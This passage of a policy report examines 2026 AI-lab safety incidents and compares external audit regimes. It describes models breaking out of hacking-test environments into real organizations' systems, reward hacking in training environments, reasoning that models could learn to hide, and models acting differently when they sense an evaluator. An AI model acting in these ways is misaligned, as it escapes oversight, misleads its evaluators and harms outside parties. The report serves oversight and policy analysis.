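Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 test runs, and in six of them a model had gained access to the systems of a real organization, affecting three organizations in total. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the access.

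The outside firm Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic believed they were sealed off from the internet, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests live or reviewed the records more thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

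In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic did not knowingly postpone closing the environments, because it did not know they were open. But part of the reason it did not know is that it had not looked, as with the unpatched servers at South Staffordshire. It is unclear from Anthropic's accounts whether anyone had already accepted that the missing checks were necessary.

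The company has since added a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It has also moved its own high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation. Outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking the isolation before every test and monitoring the test as it runs.

### Biology filters that were off for eleven months

Another lapse at Anthropic lasted longer. In May 2025 the company introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to an article in The Next Web that quotes the company's August report (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk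 Report* gives the same figures, based on his own reading of the company's report.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters and also the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. Anthropic later had a model check every message people had sent in that period, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither.

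This also looks more like ignorance than deferral. Anthropic had built the filters and apparently assumed they were running everywhere. Anyone comparing its safety policy with its public announcements would have found nothing overdue. A harmless test request sent through a contractor's account, much like the test faults that suit Rasmussen's approach, would probably have exposed the gap on the first day.

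### Near misses and lost warnings

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue even though responders knew that agents were misusing an internal service. No damage had followed, and if that reassured the staff, they made the same mistake as the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments.

But OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning, and a hacking test is likely to set off security alarms even when nothing is wrong. Suppose one in 200 of these alarms is caused by a model escaping, and stopping a test wastes $5,000 of work. Stopping after every alarm is worthwhile only if an escape does more than $1 million of damage on average. Staff who had seen only harmless alarms could easily have underestimated both the chance of an escape and the damage.

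The new 30-minute rule helps because staff don't have to estimate either number. In June, the test continued unless somebody had a good reason to stop it. Staff now need a good reason to let a test continue after a severe alert, which reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced.

The late-May sighting fits a different explanation, a failure of communication. If the leaders responsible for security never heard about it, or heard too little to understand it, they didn't postpone a response. The failure would involve deferral only if OpenAI had also neglected a reporting system it had agreed to maintain, as Capita did. OpenAI had an incident plan before the breach, but it hasn't said whether the plan required the team to report what it saw.

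Cost or competition could explain why neither company fully monitored its tests, since monitoring uses computing power and staff time that could go into building better models. However, neither company has published a budget or message showing that someone rejected monitoring for this reason. Anthropic says that it relied largely on one layer of defense, the isolation of the test environment, and that its earlier security work had "missed" tests, especially those run by outside firms. This suggests that managers misjudged where the danger was. If so, stronger penalties for delay would have done little by themselves.

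### An accident, a rival's announcement and a freeze in April

No audit uncovered the breach at OpenAI or the first three incidents at Anthropic. Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, OpenAI announced its part on July 21, and Anthropic had found its incidents by July 24. The accident involving OpenAI had led Anthropic to discover something that had gone unnoticed since April. In the following weeks, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

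OSHA's press releases had a similar effect on nearby employers. A company learns from a rival's announcement what to look for, and being caught later with the same problem becomes more embarrassing. But this kind of trigger depends on somebody noticing an accident and being willing to disclose it. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so without OpenAI's announcement the incidents might have stayed hidden.

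Outside review contributed to the fourth discovery, since Anthropic found the missing records while preparing them for METR. METR had not yet examined them, so the preparation alone was useful. But Anthropic had arranged that review because of the July incidents, so the accident at OpenAI was the original trigger.

Anthropic's account also includes a case that counts against the idea that companies act only after an accident or an audit. By spring 2026, the company was creating reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, faster than it could check them. Many were broken or let models cheat, and these problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. This backlog counts as deferral because the assurance work was known but not done.

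In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

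Staff had found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalizing the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. This discovery and the growing backlog helped prompt the freeze, and concern about the abilities of a new model, Mythos, helped prompt the wider security effort. The company seems to have escaped the capability trap, at least for a while, by moving people from production to maintenance before a visible failure. But it published this account in August, when it had strong reason to show that it had been careful before the incidents. The freeze also left some problems unsolved, because reviewers sometimes dismissed them as false alarms.

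### What outsiders could check

These cases come mostly from the companies' own accounts, and the companies chose what to investigate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their review therefore did not cover the decisions in May and June, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI ignored a warning. In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied entirely on that report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

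A company's first account can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehavior. In September, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had acted recklessly. On September 2, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there were only three incidents, or said whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident later that month.

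Even complete accounts of these incidents could not show how often AI companies defer safety work. Nobody has published how many similar alerts staff correctly dismissed. A company that never searched its records would also have no incidents to report, which is partly why Anthropic, which did search, looks worse than such a company.

State investigators may learn more about individual decisions. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Messages from late May and June could show whether employees asked for the tests to stop, who received any such request and why they let the tests continue.

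## The audits that AI companies now face

METR reviewed parts of what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 because both companies agreed. Governments have begun to ask for outside audits too. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors, Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would set stricter national rules.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, the six companies promised to monitor what their models can do, let outsiders assess their controls, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns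 day of accelerating ambition*.

The government's task force for the accord, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies in October to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force agreed these with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI:

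- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

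Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with any firm for any amount of work. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favor accredited firms, but the accord does leave these questions open.

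Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they have to settle the standards the auditor would presumably check, so some auditors may help write the standards and then judge the company against them. Desai warns that an evaluator who helped design a company's controls may not be objective about them.

### State, federal and European rules

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier AI companies to undergo outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's law with California's and New York's. The table also covers the accord, the proposed FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules.

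| Arrangement | Companies covered | Outside audit | Standard | Date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | By an auditor the company hires | Undefined | Hire by December 31, 2026 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly | The law's duties, including the company's own safety framework | From January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
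| California SB 53 | Same revenue threshold | None required | The company's own framework | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same revenue threshold | None required | The company's own framework | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Yearly | The company's framework, subject to federal minimums | A year after passage | $1 million per violation per day |
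| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | As above, plus reports by a licensed verifier at least every six months | Whether safeguards are adequate | A year after the first suitable verifier gets a license | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Outside model evaluations under the voluntary code, with exceptions | The Act and the company's framework | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

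The Illinois legislature passed its law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), although the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied" and explain each deviation if it did not. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

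The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a company's framework to cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor could therefore examine activities like the tests that went wrong in July. But the company writes the framework, so it can promise little and leave itself few commitments to break. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days of any material change. Vaughan's study of NASA illustrates the risk of letting people relax the standards they have to meet.

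The fines are also small. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum first fine is less than a day's revenue. If the company considered only money, it would pay that fine rather than commission a $3 million audit. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and customers and victims can't sue under the law. New York's law also bars private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

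California and New York rely on published frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, supports California's approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems. California legislators have begun building that capacity. One new law asks a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors, and another creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, testified at hearings on both laws. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

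### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representative Jay Obernolte's House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give auditors access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A company could not make an auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

The largest companies would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate the wording first. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier another seven to judge whether they were adequate. The government could order an extra assessment at any time to check the findings or see whether the company had made the corrections.

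A verifier could lose its license if models it had checked proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. This would give it a reason to be honest, much like the accuracy bonuses in Gujarat. The incentive may be weak, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier could keep its license for years. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of willful misconduct.

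The bill defines protection as adequate if the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that test, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion could pass despite a 1-in-20 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk.

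The daily fines are much heavier than those in Illinois. A company just above the bill's upper revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take more than a fifth of that. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that ignored the suspension order could be fined up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

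According to the same summary, the bill would override state rules on frontier AI audits, including those in Illinois. It may never pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached the floor by September 17. Trump also opposes federal legislation on the subject.

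### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a yearly audit. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds evaluations by qualified outsiders. A company may skip these if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

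The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also impose fines. Among the rules now in force, these powers are the closest thing to an inspection.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean two days of reading documents or six months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that would let outsiders tell such audits apart. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as a third party rigorously verifying a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to information that isn't public. They would examine the whole organization, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety.

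The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, and higher levels justify more confidence in the findings. Level 1 resembles the outside testing that some companies already commission, with limited time and access. Levels 2 and 3 require progressively deeper scrutiny. Level 4 is meant to be reliable enough for an international treaty, where auditors must assume that the other side may try to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

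METR's October review of Anthropic, which used only the company's own report, would probably rank low on this scale. The accord does not require a particular level, and a company could advertise a brief review and a thorough one in the same words. Stating the level in every published audit would take almost no effort.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels aren't technically ready. They want many more auditors, stronger reasons for companies to take part, and standards that keep audits from becoming checkbox exercises.

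### Too few auditors, and models that notice them

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the model. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that such experts are hard to recruit because they can earn far more elsewhere. They also move between auditors and AI companies. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

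The price of an audit may indicate how thorough it was, as it did in Gujarat. If a proper audit takes ten specialists three months, and each specialist costs $600,000 a year, the labor alone costs $1.5 million. A company that pays $300,000 for its yearly audit can't be getting all of that work.

Auditors also face a problem of access. Chiodo argues that they mainly need to talk to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who read only policies and test results would have missed those concerns.

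In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have access similar to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who share an office with employees may become reluctant to criticize them. Rotating the auditors would help but lose some expertise. Amodei would let Anthropic redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence what counts as sensitive.

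The model may also behave differently for an auditor. The nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do. A model may be able to guess from the conversation when to behave well, without the calendar that cities near air monitors needed.

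Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when nothing indicates that it's being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that human review of random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Random samples can show whether tests reflect ordinary behavior, but auditors would still need tests for dangers that ordinary use hasn't yet produced.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

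Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

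Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and policies involved. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still break a rule while doing it. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

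A written agreement before each audit on what staff may share and with whom would protect a company from leaks and its employees from later disputes. The FRONTIER Act would guarantee auditors access to personnel. Illinois bars companies from punishing covered employees who disclose violations of its law, but an employee who tells an auditor about a danger that involves no violation may have less protection.

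### How the designs compare with what has worked

Studies of inspections and commitment devices favor auditors whom the company doesn't choose, independent rechecks, publicity, and penalties that grow with delay.

| Feature | White House accord | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | No | No | No, but the government licenses verifiers | When the Commission appoints experts |
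| Independent rechecks | No | None required | When the government orders them | Possible through the Commission's own evaluations |
| Published findings | None promised | Redacted report | Redacted report | Limited |
| Penalty that grows with delay | No | Higher fines for repeat violations | Daily fines | Fines can reflect how long a violation lasted |

The accord has none of these features. It resembles the deadlines people set for themselves, which ranked last among the commitment devices, although public attention may make a missed deadline more embarrassing. Illinois adds publicity, which may influence companies more than its fines do, just as OSHA's press releases influenced employers. The FRONTIER Act has the strongest design, but it is only a bill. The EU has the strongest powers now in force, and their effect depends on how often the Commission uses them.

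None of the four has a general rule that takes the choice of auditor away from the company, and Gujarat's experiment suggests that this is the most serious omission. Illinois could partly fix this without changing who pays, by assigning auditors from a list of qualified firms. But so few firms are qualified that the state might struggle to find each company an auditor that hasn't recently done business with it.

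### Predictions that could prove wrong

The economic models and the evidence on audits suggest what should happen next:

- **At least five of the six companies will name an auditor by December 31, 2026, and most will do so in the last two weeks.** Two missed deadlines would prove this wrong, as would a majority of announcements before December 18.
- **No more than one of the six will publish a completed outside audit of its internal controls by June 30, 2027.** The companies promised only to hire an auditor, so the remaining work has no deadline. Three published audits would be strong evidence that a soft commitment can achieve more than its terms require.
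- **Companies will make their frameworks easier to satisfy in the second half of 2027.** Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the month it had to meet it, and the Illinois audits will give every large developer a similar motive. The prediction fails if most frameworks contain at least as many specific, checkable promises in January 2028 as they do now.
- **At least three-quarters of the first Illinois audits will find substantial compliance.** Auditors whom companies choose have reason to be lenient, and "substantially" leaves them room. A lower share would suggest that publicity and the auditors' reputations matter more than who hires them.

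Present bias and rational delay both predict a rush in late December, so a rush would not show why the companies had waited. It also would not prove that the accord caused the work, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already expanded their safety efforts after the July incidents. A change at companies that had no similar incident and no earlier outside review would be better evidence of the accord's effect.

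### The case for early, soft audits

The main argument for starting audits under the accord, even if they are likely to be weak, instead of waiting for a law with proper penalties is that auditors learn by auditing. Suppose 40 people can now do this work well, the Illinois audits will need 80, and each experienced auditor can train one newcomer a year on real cases. Starting in January 2027 would produce enough auditors by January 2028, while waiting until the law requires audits would leave the first year's audits with half the people they need.

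Early audits can also show how much access costs, which records are missing and which tests a model can recognize as tests. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies try an audit before the Illinois requirement begins, while there is still time to fix any problems it finds. A company that doesn't risk a fine also has less reason to hide faults, and its staff face less of the pressure that Karnofsky described.

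The audits could give the empty comfort that Power described. Auditors who begin by pleasing their clients may also keep doing so in mandatory audits, and companies could cite the accord as proof that they don't need a law. These risks are smaller if each report states its scope, its assurance level and what the company refused to show.

Trial audits also let a company test its auditor with a deliberate fault, modeled on the lapse in Anthropic's biology filters. The company could switch off a safety filter on a platform that only its own testers use, tell one board member, and see whether the auditor finds the fault. If the auditor missed it, the company and the state would still have time before 2028 to improve the method or find another auditor.
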